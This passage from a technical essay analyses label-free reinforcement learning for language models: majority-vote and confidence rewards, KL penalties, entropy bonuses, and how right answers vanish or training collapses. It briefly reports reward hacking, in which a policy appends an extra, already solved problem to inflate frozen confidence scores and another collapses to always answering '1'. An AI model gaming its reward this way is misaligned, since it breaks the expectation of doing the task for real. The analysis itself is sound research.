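Suppose five of eight rollouts agree on an answer that Lean can't confirm, two give answer B and one gives answer C. With the published settings, ResZero assigns a reward of about −0.002 to each of the five, +0.108 to each B and −0.204 to C. GRPO's normalisation turns these into advantages of −0.03, +1.20 and −2.26, so the update barely changes the probability of the majority answer and moves probability from C to B. If the three remaining answers were all different, each would get an advantage of +1.29 and each of the five −0.77. In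 both cases the majority gains nothing from its size, which probably explains why the number of distinct answers stays up.

A high count doesn't show that the extra answers are good, so Chen and colleagues also report pass@k on mathematics benchmarks, with k between 4 and 16. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, JURY-RL beat training on true answers by 4.1 percentage points in pass@k and 2.3 in pass@1. On Qwen2.5-7B, it gained 1.6 points in pass@k and 1.5 in pass@1. Pass@k normally rises when pass@1 does, so the smaller model's result is some evidence of broader coverage, but the larger model's is hardly any. Lean also supplies information about correctness that voting lacks, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of preserving more answers from the benefit of better rewards.

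### A rare right answer against a wrong majority

In labelled training, it is easy to see why a varied policy is useful. If one rollout in 32 is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of +5.57, so a rare right answer produces a strong push whenever it appears. How often it appears depends on the size of the group. An answer with probability $p$ is missing from all $n$ rollouts with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

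If an answer has probability $p = 0.02$ per rollout, a group of 32 rollouts misses it 52% of the time and a group of 8 misses it 85% of the time. It takes 149 rollouts to have a 95% chance of sampling the answer at least once. The trainer samples a new group each time the prompt comes up, so an answer missed once can still appear later. If its probability stayed at 0.02, it would appear at least once in ten groups of 8 about 80% of the time.

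Under a consensus reward, though, turning up only earns the answer a penalty. Staying out of the sample isn't safe either, because raising the majority answer takes probability from everything else. In the sharpening theorem the minority answers keep their proportions to one another, so a right answer shrinks along with the rest. Starting from a 2% share against a wrong majority of 40%, it fades as follows:

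| Share of the wrong majority answer | Share of the right answer | Chance that 32 rollouts miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 52% |
| 80% | 0.67% | 81% |
| 98% | 0.07% | 98% |

Preserving a right answer is worthwhile only if it can eventually win the vote. If the model gives the right answer 2% of the time and another answer 40% of the time, the right answer wins in fewer than one in 100,000 groups of 32 samples. At 30% against 35%, with the other answers scattered, it wins about a third of the time, and a few such wins could make it the most common answer. Larger groups make a rare answer more likely to appear but make a runner-up less likely to win by chance.

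The recovery argument for label-free training seems to me to depend mainly on how common the right answer already is. Variety among answers is useful when the right one is a close competitor and nearly useless when it's rare. A close contest is also risky, because a right answer that leads by a few points can be overtaken in the same way.

### Right answers that lose their lead

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (May 2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such losses by training three small models with TTRL and comparing the share of correct rollouts on each problem at the start and end. Overall, the models reliably solved 44.5% of problems from start to finish, went from wrong to right on 0.7%, and got worse on 21.6% that they could solve at the start. Losses therefore outnumbered new successes by about 31 to 1.

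Lin and colleagues propose a label-free warning sign called the flip rate, the fraction of problems whose pseudo-label changes from one step to the next. It rises early in training, while votes are split among several answers, and then drops as the votes settle. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of the samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had dropped. Lin and colleagues call the early period the correct-answer extinction window. Problems that got worse rarely recovered.

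On the problems that ended up worse or were always wrong, the right answer initially won the vote about 58% of the time, but almost never did by the last third of training. Because the right answer often led early on, sharpening a stable majority would often have locked it in. Unlucky votes or updates from other prompts must have overturned it, and extra variety might have made the reversal easier.

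The size of the damage is doubtful. Lin and colleagues select these problems partly by their final results, so some of the decline comes from the selection. They also report that 53.8% of MATH-500 problems got worse for the Llama model, by 0.63 on average, while its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Losses of that size would lower accuracy by 34 percentage points, and no other group of problems gained nearly enough to offset them. The losses and the overall accuracy were probably measured at different stages of training or with different sampling settings. For Qwen3-4B, only 0.8% of MATH-500 problems got worse and 0.4% went from wrong to right, so the effect may mostly occur in weaker models.

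### Corrections that come from other problems

In the 25 single-problem runs by He and colleagues, the greedy answer changed in three, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The confidence reward usually favoured a correct rollout in the two runs that improved, while in the third the favoured rollout alternated between right and wrong. The model became more confident on all three problems as it trained. Two corrections in 25 runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they don't look like cases where a minority answer was preserved and eventually prevailed.

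He and colleagues tested the recovery argument more directly on 32 problems with wrong majorities. They sampled 64 responses to each candidate problem and kept the problems where a wrong answer had more than 40% of the votes. Training used only eight rollouts per problem, so luck occasionally produced a right pseudo-label. At a few early steps, one or two of the 32 pseudo-labels were right, but this did not lead to recovery on the training problems.

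The gains on separate contest problems therefore didn't require right answers to survive on the training prompts. The model only had to be able to produce right answers to the contest problems, and training could then make those answers more likely through the shared parameters. Preserving minority answers on each prompt also doesn't stop a constant answer from taking over a large training set, because that answer can spread from prompts where it is already dominant.

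### Giving minority answers more weight

Under TTRL-Guard, a method from Lin and colleagues, a correct answer that loses the majority vote can still earn some reward. While a problem's pseudo-label keeps flipping, any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes also earns a small positive reward. The method also lowers rewards when labels are unstable and skips some updates on problems where the label was once contested but has since stopped changing.

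The quarter threshold protects close competitors but not an answer with a 2% share. The minority reward alone raised average accuracy over four test sets from 24.1% to 27.6% on the Llama model, and by about two points on each of the two Qwen models. The full method reached 29.2% on Llama. Its headline result, a 54% relative gain on AIME 2025, is a rise from 15.6% to 24.1%, or about two and a half more problems out of 30. Lin and colleagues recommend the method for models that start between 30% and 70% accuracy, and warn that settings tuned on one dataset may fail on another.

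Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, published in August 2026, replace the count of votes with a measure of how strongly rollouts support one another:

1. Link every pair of rollouts that have the same final answer. Rollouts with different answers have no link.
2. Make the link stronger when the two texts share more wording, and when the policy assigned both of them high average log-probability.
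3. Give all rollouts equal weight, then repeatedly shift weight toward those with strong links to other heavily weighted rollouts, until the weights settle.
4. Use the answer with the most weight as the pseudo-label, and give larger rewards to rollouts with stronger links to the winning group.

Equal starting weights give larger groups an advantage. If a right group of $n^*$ rollouts has link strength $c^*$, and a wrong group of $m$ rollouts has link strength $c_w$, the right group wins only when

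$$c^* > \frac{m-1}{n^*-1}\, c_w$$

For 8 right rollouts to beat 24 wrong ones, the links in the right group must be 3.3 times as strong as those in the wrong group. With the published settings, shared wording can make them at most 1.8 times as strong, because links range from 0.55 to 1 before confidence is counted. Most of the difference therefore has to come from confidence. In the reported measurements, right rollouts were confident enough to cut the required ratio to 0.29 of its original value, or about 0.95 in this example. A right answer that appears only once has no links, so it can never win.

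CoRE rescues minority answers that are already consistent and confident, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding diversity. Among rollouts with the winning answer, an unusual derivation earns less than one that resembles the others, which would tend to reduce the variety of reasoning paths. Mehrish and Vascon report single-attempt accuracy, which wouldn't reveal that reduction.

Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 percentage points over the untrained models, compared with 20.4 for ordinary voting. Using only the links or only the confidence did about as well as voting. The extra 1.3 points came mostly from harder problems where the rollouts disagreed, and CoRE gave little help where there was no coherent group of correct rollouts. Its largest gain over voting, 7.5 points, came on the science questions of GPQA with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but a vote weighted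 by confidence did better there, at 36.2% against 28.7% for CoRE.

### Changing the samples before the vote

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-TTRL*, also from August 2026, keep the vote unchanged but change the rollouts that go into it. They began with a diagnostic run that sorted groups by the share of the most common answer. In groups with a share below 25%, wrong rollouts often received large positive advantages. Groups at 75% or more had reliable pseudo-labels but only small positive advantages.

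Hi-TTRL first samples half of a group. If the agreement falls within a target range, training proceeds with that half. Otherwise the method writes short openings, called hints, and the policy completes them to supply the other half. It draws the hints approximately from the current policy with every probability raised to a power $\alpha$:

$$q_\alpha(h) \propto \pi(h)^\alpha$$

When agreement is too low, $\alpha$ is above 1 and all the new rollouts continue from one long, likely opening. When it is too high, $\alpha$ is below 1 and they start from four shorter, more varied openings. The final vote covers both halves.

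Xu and colleagues measured what the hints did to Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MINERVA benchmark. In groups with low agreement, the hints changed the pseudo-label on a substantial fraction of prompts by reducing variety, and average rollout accuracy rose. In groups with high agreement, the varied openings lowered rollout accuracy and left the pseudo-label unchanged. They also produced dissenting rollouts, which GRPO needs to make any update. If 28 of 32 rollouts agree, each dissenter gets an advantage of −2.65, so the added variety strengthens the push toward the existing majority. This is useful when the majority is right, but it would speed up the lock-in when the majority is wrong.

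This push can still be valuable. On AMC 2023, an American school contest, encouraging variety only in groups with high agreement raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 48.2% under TTRL to 53.7%. Encouraging convergence only in groups with low agreement gave 47.6%, and the full method gave 54.5%. On a smaller model, neither half did much alone, but together they added about three points. Averaged over five benchmarks, Hi-TTRL beat TTRL by 7.4 points on the smallest model and 1.5 on the largest. Xu and colleagues repeated each evaluation ten times, which reduces test noise but doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

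They also tried adjusting token-level randomness, using a lower sampling temperature for groups that disagreed and a higher one for groups that agreed. On MINERVA, this cut the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 30.6% under TTRL to 23.7%, while the hints raised it to 32.7%.

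## The KL penalty to a reference model

Changing the vote, or the samples that go into it, doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the model that training began with. A KL penalty discourages that movement. The trainer keeps a frozen reference model in memory, computes the probability it gives to each rollout, and subtracts a penalty when the policy's probability has moved away from it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007, which Ziegler and colleagues applied to language models in 2019. When the penalty's coefficient is zero, the objective doesn't involve the starting model, so nothing in it discourages the policy from losing abilities that the reward doesn't cover.

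### What the penalty measures

For one prompt, the divergence of the policy from the reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Trainers can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate the divergence from the text they sample. For a sampled token, let $\rho$ be the reference's probability divided by the policy's. Shafayat and colleagues use the estimate $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$, which is never negative and averages to the true divergence. If a token has a probability of 0.9 under the policy and 0.6 under the reference, the estimate is 0.07 nats. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0001, it is 7.5 nats.

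Like entropy, the divergence splits into a part for final answers and a part for the reasoning behind them. With $q(a)$ for the share of answer $a$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_a q(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid a) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

A consensus reward depends only on the final answer, so changing the relative probabilities of the reasoning paths that lead to an answer increases the KL penalty without increasing the reward. At the optimum, these paths keep the relative probabilities they have under the reference model, however small the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is. A weak penalty may therefore help preserve the variety of reasoning paths, since it mainly has to counteract random drift from sampling.

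For final answers, the penalty competes with the reward but is surprisingly small. Moving an answer from a 40% share to 100%, with its reasoning unchanged, adds $\ln(1/0.4) = 0.92$ nats to the KL divergence and raises the expected consensus reward by 0.6. At $\beta = 0.005$, the penalty for complete agreement is less than 0.005 in reward.

### Fixed and moving references

For a fixed reward, the exact optimum is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ up to normalisation, whatever the reference model. Its implications for a whole run depend on whether the reference changes. The sharpening theorem by He and colleagues assumes that the current policy becomes the new reference at every update, so a larger $\beta$ slows convergence but never stops it. The theorem does not cover training with a fixed reference, where the penalty keeps measuring drift from the starting model.

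Suppose the same answer wins every vote and starts with a share $p_0$. With a fixed reference, the penalised objective has its maximum where

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The share rises until its log-odds have grown by $1/\beta$, and then it stops. For a starting share of 0.4:

| β | Fixed reference, final share | Moving reference, after two full steps | Moving reference, after five full steps |
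|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.9999 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | practically 1 |
| 0.005 | practically 1 | practically 1 | practically 1 |

These figures are derived rather than measured, and they count the reward and the divergence over whole responses. They suggest that the useful range of $\beta$ is from roughly 0.2 to 1 or more. At $\beta = 0.005$, the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, so a fixed reference has no practical effect on its final probability.

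The penalty does not distinguish between right and wrong majorities. On a prompt where a wrong answer starts with 40% and the right one with 20%, the right answer's share falls to 12% at $\beta = 1$, 6% at 0.5, and 0.3% at 0.2. A $\beta$ large enough to preserve the right answer also holds back learning on prompts where the majority is right.

The earlier example of 100 questions shows the trade-off, if the wrong favourites on 40 of them also start at 60%. The fixed-reference optimum gives:

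| β | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% | 93% |
| 1 | 52% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 71% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 61% |
| 0 | 60% | 60% |

In this model, a stronger penalty preserves coverage but lowers single-attempt accuracy. If each prompt trained in isolation, there would be little reason to use a penalty except to protect pass@k. The stronger reason to use one is that training on one prompt affects others.

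### A constant answer is expensive, but not by much

A model that answers "1" to every problem earns the full consensus reward, and so does a model that always gives the starting model's most likely answer. Without a penalty, the two policies are equally good under the training objective. If the starting model, used as a fixed reference, answers "1" to a given problem one time in 10,000 and gives its most likely answer 40% of the time, then always answering "1" has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference on that problem, compared with 0.92 for always giving the most likely answer. Any positive $\beta$ therefore makes always answering "1" suboptimal.

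The margin is only $8.3\beta$, which at $\beta = 0.001$ is 0.008 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. A difference that small matters only if training finds the optimum, and gradient steps may reach the constant answer first because it is easier to learn. With a moving reference, even this margin disappears, because a policy that has drifted toward "1" becomes the next reference.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (October 2026) analyses how collapse spreads in a simplified model with many problems, each with a self-reinforcing drift toward its preferred answer. A disturbance shared by all problems grows exactly when the average slope of that drift is positive. A fixed-reference penalty pulls every problem back toward its starting point, so it should lower that slope, and a large enough $\beta$ might prevent the spread entirely. That last step is inferred from the criterion and still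 needs to be tested experimentally. The result means that we can't judge whether a whole run is safe from the optimum for one prompt, because collapse also depends on the number of training problems.

### A threshold for confidence rewards

With a reward for confidence, the reward itself changes as the policy sharpens. Suppose the reward is $c\log\pi(y)$, which is the trajectory-level reward before any averaging, with weight $c$. The penalised objective with a fixed reference becomes

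$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c\log\pi(y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = (\beta - c)\,H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy over whole responses. If $\beta > c$, the objective still favours entropy and has a single optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,\beta/(\beta - c)}$$

If $\beta$ is at or below $c$, entropy no longer helps, and the best policy always writes the response that is most probable under the reference model. When $\beta$ is below $c$, however, always writing any one response is a local optimum, because moving a tiny share of probability away from it loses more on the entropy term than it can gain on the likelihood term. Training could therefore settle on a response that is less probable under the reference model.

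With $c = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the exponent is 2, and the three responses from the earlier example, at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, settle at 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With a moving reference, the probabilities reached these values after one update and soon became more concentrated. At $\beta = 1.1$ the exponent is 11, and the first response has 99.6% of the probability. So a penalty only slightly above the threshold prevents complete determinism in theory, but in practice the model still gives nearly the same response every time.

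Over repeated full updates with a fixed reference, each update gives $\pi_{k+1} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\pi_k^{\,c/\beta}$. If training starts from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy is always proportional to a power of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For $c/\beta = 0.5$, the exponents run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approach 2. If the reference is reset to the current policy before each update, they run 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and grow without limit. For $c/\beta = 2$, they grow without limit even with a fixed reference, running 1, 3, 7, 15.

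The result carries over only partly to the other confidence rewards. For responses of equal length, the total token-entropy reward has the same expected value as the trajectory-level reward, so its objective has the same threshold. But a policy-gradient update treats each reward as fixed and ignores how changing the policy would change it. The ignored term averages to zero for the trajectory-level reward but not for token entropy, so training on token entropy may not converge to the objective's optimum. Self-certainty has no threshold, because it rises without limit as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero, while the KL penalty for removing those tokens stays finite.

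### How averaging and normalisation change β

The threshold compares $\beta$ with the weight of the reward over a whole response, and training recipes rescale both.

Confidence rewards are usually averaged over tokens, which makes $c = 1/T$ for a response of $T$ tokens. With 1,000 tokens and a penalty summed over the response, the threshold falls to 0.001. A coefficient of 0.005 would then be well above the threshold, and the exponent would be only 1.25. If the trainer also averages the penalty over tokens, the two divisions cancel and the threshold is 1 again. The same reported value of $\beta$ can therefore be above the threshold in one codebase and below it in another.

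GRPO's normalisation instead weakens the penalty relative to the reward. It divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ within the group but leaves a penalty in the loss unchanged, which has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$. If the reward is each rollout's average log-probability, with a weight of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.02 within the group, normalisation raises the weight to 0.05, ten times a $\beta$ of 0.005. As the rollouts become more alike, $\sigma$ shrinks and so does the effective penalty, so a $\beta$ that is large enough at the start of a run can become too small later.

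Voting has a similar problem. When seven of eight rollouts agree, $\sigma$ is 0.33, and when 31 of 32 agree, it is 0.17. *Co-RL* (2026), which analyses majority voting as a dynamical system, gives the expected push toward the winning answer for a group of $K$ rollouts, of which $C$ have that answer. Adding a fixed-reference penalty to the loss gives a balance point where

$$\mathbb{E}_C\!\left[\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right] = \beta\,p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)$$

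This again assumes that the same answer always wins. For a starting share of 0.4 and $\beta = 1$, the numerical solution gives a final share of 0.86 with groups of eight and 0.99 with groups of 32, compared with 0.64 without normalisation. Larger groups make the vote more reliable but weaken the penalty.

Putting the penalty inside the reward avoids this, because the normalisation then divides both parts by the same number. The balance point therefore stays at the value given by the simple formula.

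### What label-free runs have found

He and colleagues added a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ to majority-vote training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It brought small early gains, made training more variable, and delayed collapse by about 40 steps, which is modest given that one pass through their data takes about 270 steps. For the confidence rewards except self-certainty, the penalty had little effect on training or test accuracy and did not prevent collapse. The two entropy rewards benefited slightly more than the others, in that their most confident responses were right somewhat more often. The self-certainty exception is weak evidence for the penalty, because that reward had also declined slowly in their main comparison of methods.

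He and colleagues conclude that a penalty designed for fixed rewards cannot stabilise training when the rewards change with the policy. They suggest that training oscillates between the reward's pull toward sharpening and the penalty's pull toward the reference. Given the derivations above, a simpler explanation is that $\beta = 0.005$ was too small. A changing reward still has a balance point if the reference is fixed and $\beta$ is large enough, at least for voting and for the trajectory-level reward without normalisation. Their experiments show only that small penalties don't work.

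SRT used an even smaller coefficient, 0.001. Shafayat and colleagues put the penalty in the reward and trained with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so normalisation can't have weakened it. Their model still collapsed into a few stray tokens followed by a boxed "1". Suppose such a response contains five stray tokens that each add 7.5 nats to the penalty before scaling. Even if the penalty is summed over the whole response, it subtracts only about 0.04 from the reward, far less than the consensus reward of 1.

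The sharp rise in divergence during the collapse was more useful as a warning, because it can be computed without labels. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, the divergence stayed well below its level in the collapsed run, and accuracy held up over three passes through the data. They recommend early stopping with a small labelled validation set, but a jump in the divergence might serve the same purpose without labels. This idea would need testing on other rewards, because a run that declines gradually may never produce a clear jump.

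Confidence rewards also cause collapse on code. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems with four confidence rewards and no KL penalty. The average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps, while training on real tests kept it at about 5,300. Accuracy on separate programming problems rose early under the confidence rewards, then levelled off or fell.

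*Safety Instincts* (2025), which rewards low entropy to make models resist harmful requests, used somewhat larger coefficients. Training worked best with $\beta$ between 0.0005 and 0.005, and at 0.001 the model defended itself successfully 99.1% of the time. At 0.01 that fell to 93.6%, which the paper attributes to the penalty constraining training too much. If a coefficient of 0.01 already holds a model back, the reward's effective weight in that setup must have been far below 1, as the calculation for averaged rewards would suggest. Zhao and colleagues also varied the penalty in Intuitor and found that it trades off stability against performance, with moderate values giving the best accuracy.

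A brief literature search, which may have missed some work, found no label-free run with a KL coefficient $\beta$ above 0.01. The range where the theory predicts a real limit on consensus training, around 0.2 to 1, appears to be largely untested. This is probably because researchers tune $\beta$ for accuracy, and a penalty strong enough to stop the policy from sharpening also removes much of the early gain in accuracy.

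### Small penalties in labelled training

Small coefficients have looked better when the rewards come from true answers. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. Without a countermeasure, token entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.0001$ reduced the drop, as did a looser clipping rule and an adaptive entropy bonus. Their final recipe combined the penalty with the looser clipping rule and left out the adaptive bonus because it added another sensitive setting to tune.

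A coefficient of 0.0001 can't keep token entropy higher by changing the optimum for the rewarded answers, where the odds would still grow by a factor of $e^{10{,}000}$. Splitting the divergence suggests a more plausible explanation. The penalty acts on everything the reward leaves undecided, such as the wording and the choice among valid derivations, and a small steady pull can limit drift there. Token entropy mostly reflects this variation, so it can stay higher while the final answers converge just as fast. This is harmless in labelled training, where the answers converge on the right one.

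*ReToolSQL* (2026) reports a similar effect for a Gemma model that learns to write database queries. One run had no penalty, and the other used $\beta = 0.005$ for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and none after that. Token entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 without the penalty. With the penalty, it fell to 0.20 over about twice as many steps, and greedy accuracy was 2.09% better. The schedule therefore delayed the narrowing but did not stop it. A penalty toward a reference can also preserve only the variety that the reference already has, and a larger model in the same work, with 31 billion parameters, started at an entropy of only 0.17. Its entropy fell to between 0.02 and 0.08, although the schedule gave the best results there too.

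Some of the instability in these runs does not come from wrong pseudo-labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trained Phi4-mini only on samples with true labels and masked out the rest. Without a KL constraint, both ordinary GRPO and the paper's own variant still tended to collapse. A KL penalty might also prevent this kind of collapse in a label-free run, without stopping the vote from reinforcing itself.

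Researchers disagree about whether labelled training needs the penalty. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, leave it out and cite evidence that doing so improves performance and broadens exploration. Liu and colleagues think leaving it out suits base models that have not been fine-tuned. Their own model already wrote coherent reasoning at the start of training, so staying close to it was more useful.

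They also found that with a fixed reference, the KL term takes up more of the loss as the policy improves, and the updates shrink. They therefore reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy from time to time, and reset the optimiser's internal state as well. When they extended their first run without a reset, its score on a set of programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset allowed further improvement.

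In label-free training the same reset would be risky. Each reset lets the log-odds of the majority answer grow by another $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, a 40% answer could rise to 64% before the first reset, 83% before the second and 93% before the third. A reset also returns the measured divergence to zero, which would erase the warning sign seen in SRT's runs. Liu and colleagues could reset safely because true answers kept correcting the policy and because they could use validation scores to decide when to reset.

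### Freezing the reward

A frozen model can also supply the reward. Before training, Shafayat and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote once on the training problems and stored the winning answers. They then rewarded the policy for matching those answers. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes from the changing policy, and accuracy was about as good. A policy that always gives the same answer is rewarded only on problems where that answer matches the stored one.

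For confidence rewards, freezing the model that computes the reward removes the threshold. If the reward is $c\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the penalised optimum is proportional to the reference raised to the power $1 + c/\beta$, and this exponent is finite for every positive $\beta$. With $c = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ the exponent is 3, whereas a reward based on the current policy would make the policy collapse to a single response. The threshold therefore comes from the feedback between policy and reward.

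Frozen confidence scores can be exploited, however. When Zhao and colleagues scored self-certainty with the unchanging starting model, the policy learned after about 100 steps to append an extra problem, already solved, to each answer. This raised the score while responses grew longer and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current policy did the scoring. A stored vote is harder to exploit this way because only the final answer counts, so extra text can't change whether it matches.

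Stored votes can still fail if training continues on old samples for too long, as it did in He and colleagues' run of 1,024 updates on one batch. Labels stored at the start also keep every early mistake, whereas fresh votes can improve as the policy does. Shafayat and colleagues' results suggest that, for their model, this drawback was small compared with the gain in stability.

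## Entropy bonuses

Unlike a KL penalty, an entropy bonus needs no reference model. It adds a payment for uncertainty to the objective, so that for one prompt the trainer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

Williams and Peng introduced the entropy bonus in 1991, and it became standard in reinforcement learning for games and robots (Shen, 2025, *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*). It often helps a great deal in those fields but has helped much less in language models.

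### A penalty with noise as the reference

Suppose there are $N$ possible responses, and let $U$ be the distribution that gives each the same probability. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, U) = \ln N - H(\pi)$$

so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference model writes random tokens. The optimum for a fixed reward is $\pi^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\alpha}$, which is the earlier formula without the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Responses that earn the same reward end up equally likely, whether they are fluent or gibberish.

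In practice, trainers add the average token entropy over the sampled positions. They usually divide the reward term by the length of the response too, so the reward for a response should be compared with $\alpha$ times its total token entropy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform choice has an entropy of 11.5 nats, so a thousand random tokens have a total entropy of about 11,500 nats. At $\alpha = 0.001$, that gives a bonus of 11.5, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer.

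Training can still stay near a competent policy, because a little noise reduces accuracy before it adds much to the entropy bonus. Suppose each next-token distribution gives up 1% of its probability to random tokens. This adds about 0.17 nats per token, or 171 nats over the response, and puts roughly ten random tokens into the text. The extra entropy adds 0.17 to the objective at $\alpha = 0.001$ and 0.86 at $\alpha = 0.005$, almost as much as a right answer. This is a rough calculation, but it fits what Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with true answers. Training was stable with a coefficient of 0.001. At 0.005, the entropy exploded by step 40, the next-token distribution became nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and the output turned into meaningless strings.

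### Adding the bonus to a confidence reward

Prabhudesai and colleagues remark that older methods for training agents without external rewards mostly maximise entropy, whereas their own reward minimises it. Putting both into one objective shows the conflict. With the trajectory-level reward $c\log\pi(y)$ and a bonus on the entropy over whole responses,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c\log\pi(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) = (\alpha - c)\,H(\pi)$$

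If $\alpha$ is below $c$, the best policy always gives the same response, and it doesn't matter which one. If $\alpha$ is above $c$, the best policy is uniform over all responses. If they are equal, the objective is zero everywhere and training has no gradient to follow. The fixed-reference KL penalty left a second term, $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$, that let training settle between these extremes, but the entropy bonus leaves no such term.

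The path is as revealing as the end point. If each update takes a step of size $\eta$ from the current policy, as in the sharpening theorem, then

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)^{\,1+\eta(c-\alpha)}$$

Take again the three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let $\eta c = 0.1$. The share of the most probable response becomes:

| Bonus relative to the reward | After 10 updates | After 20 | After 40 |
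|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 74% | 97% | practically 100% |
| α = 0.5c | 60% | 74% | 97% |
| α = c | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| α = 1.5c | 43% | 39% | 35% |

A bonus half as large as the reward makes the decline take about twice as long. The policy still passes through the same distributions, because each one is the starting distribution raised to a power and renormalized. Accuracy would reach the same peak and then fall to the same level.

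GRPO's normalisation makes the balance at $\alpha = c$ harder to hold. As the policy sharpens, the normalisation probably strengthens the reward relative to an entropy bonus in the loss, as it does relative to a KL penalty. If the policy drifts toward noise, the normalisation weakens the reward. A small departure from the balance in either direction would then grow.

An adaptive coefficient, which rises when entropy is too low and falls when it is too high, could hold entropy at a chosen level. In this single-prompt model, holding it at its starting level would be pointless, because the only power of the starting policy with that entropy is the starting policy itself, so the coefficient would cancel the effect of the reward. Any gain would have to come from effects that the model leaves out, such as learning shared between prompts.

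The reward and the bonus cancel exactly only when they measure the same thing. A token-entropy reward and the bonus still add up to one term in the objective, but they update the model differently. The reward makes openings that lead to predictable text more likely, while a bonus in the loss directly flattens each next-token distribution. The two might therefore not cancel exactly in a real training run.

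*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes entropy rewards as a reverse KL divergence and self-certainty, Intuitor's reward, as a forward one. Entropy can't exceed $\ln|\mathcal{V}|$, but self-certainty has no upper limit, so no finite bonus weight makes the combined objective safe. In the earlier four-token example, moving the likely token from 0.97 to 0.997 raises self-certainty by 1.72 and lowers entropy by 0.14. This sharpening increases the combined objective even when the bonus is weighted five times as heavily as the reward. At a probability of 0.7, the same bonus pushes toward noise instead, so the outcome depends on the token's starting probability.

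Scoring with a frozen model avoids the problem, as it did with a KL penalty. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), the reward is the likelihood of the policy's response under a separate, unchanging verifier model such as Gemma-3. If that reward is $c\log\pi_{\text{ver}}(y)$, adding a bonus gives the optimum

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ver}}(y)^{\,c/\alpha}$$

which is stable for any positive $\alpha$ and equals the verifier's own distribution when $\alpha = c$. The paper puts its reward into GRPO without other changes to the training loop, so it doesn't test this combination.

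### Rewarding answers and paying for tokens

A consensus reward pays a flat 1 for the majority answer, however probable that answer already is, so a bonus on answer entropy does have a balance point. If $n$ answers are possible and the same one always wins, its share settles at

$$q^* = \frac{e^{1/\alpha}}{e^{1/\alpha} + n - 1}$$

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so $n = 1{,}000$. The majority answer's probability settles at 13% when $\alpha = 0.2$ and at 96% when $\alpha = 0.1$. The useful range of $\alpha$ is narrow and depends on the number of possible answers. The other 999 answers end up equally likely, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ each gets about 0.004%, including a right answer that began at 20%. A KL penalty would at least keep the minority answers in their original proportions to one another.

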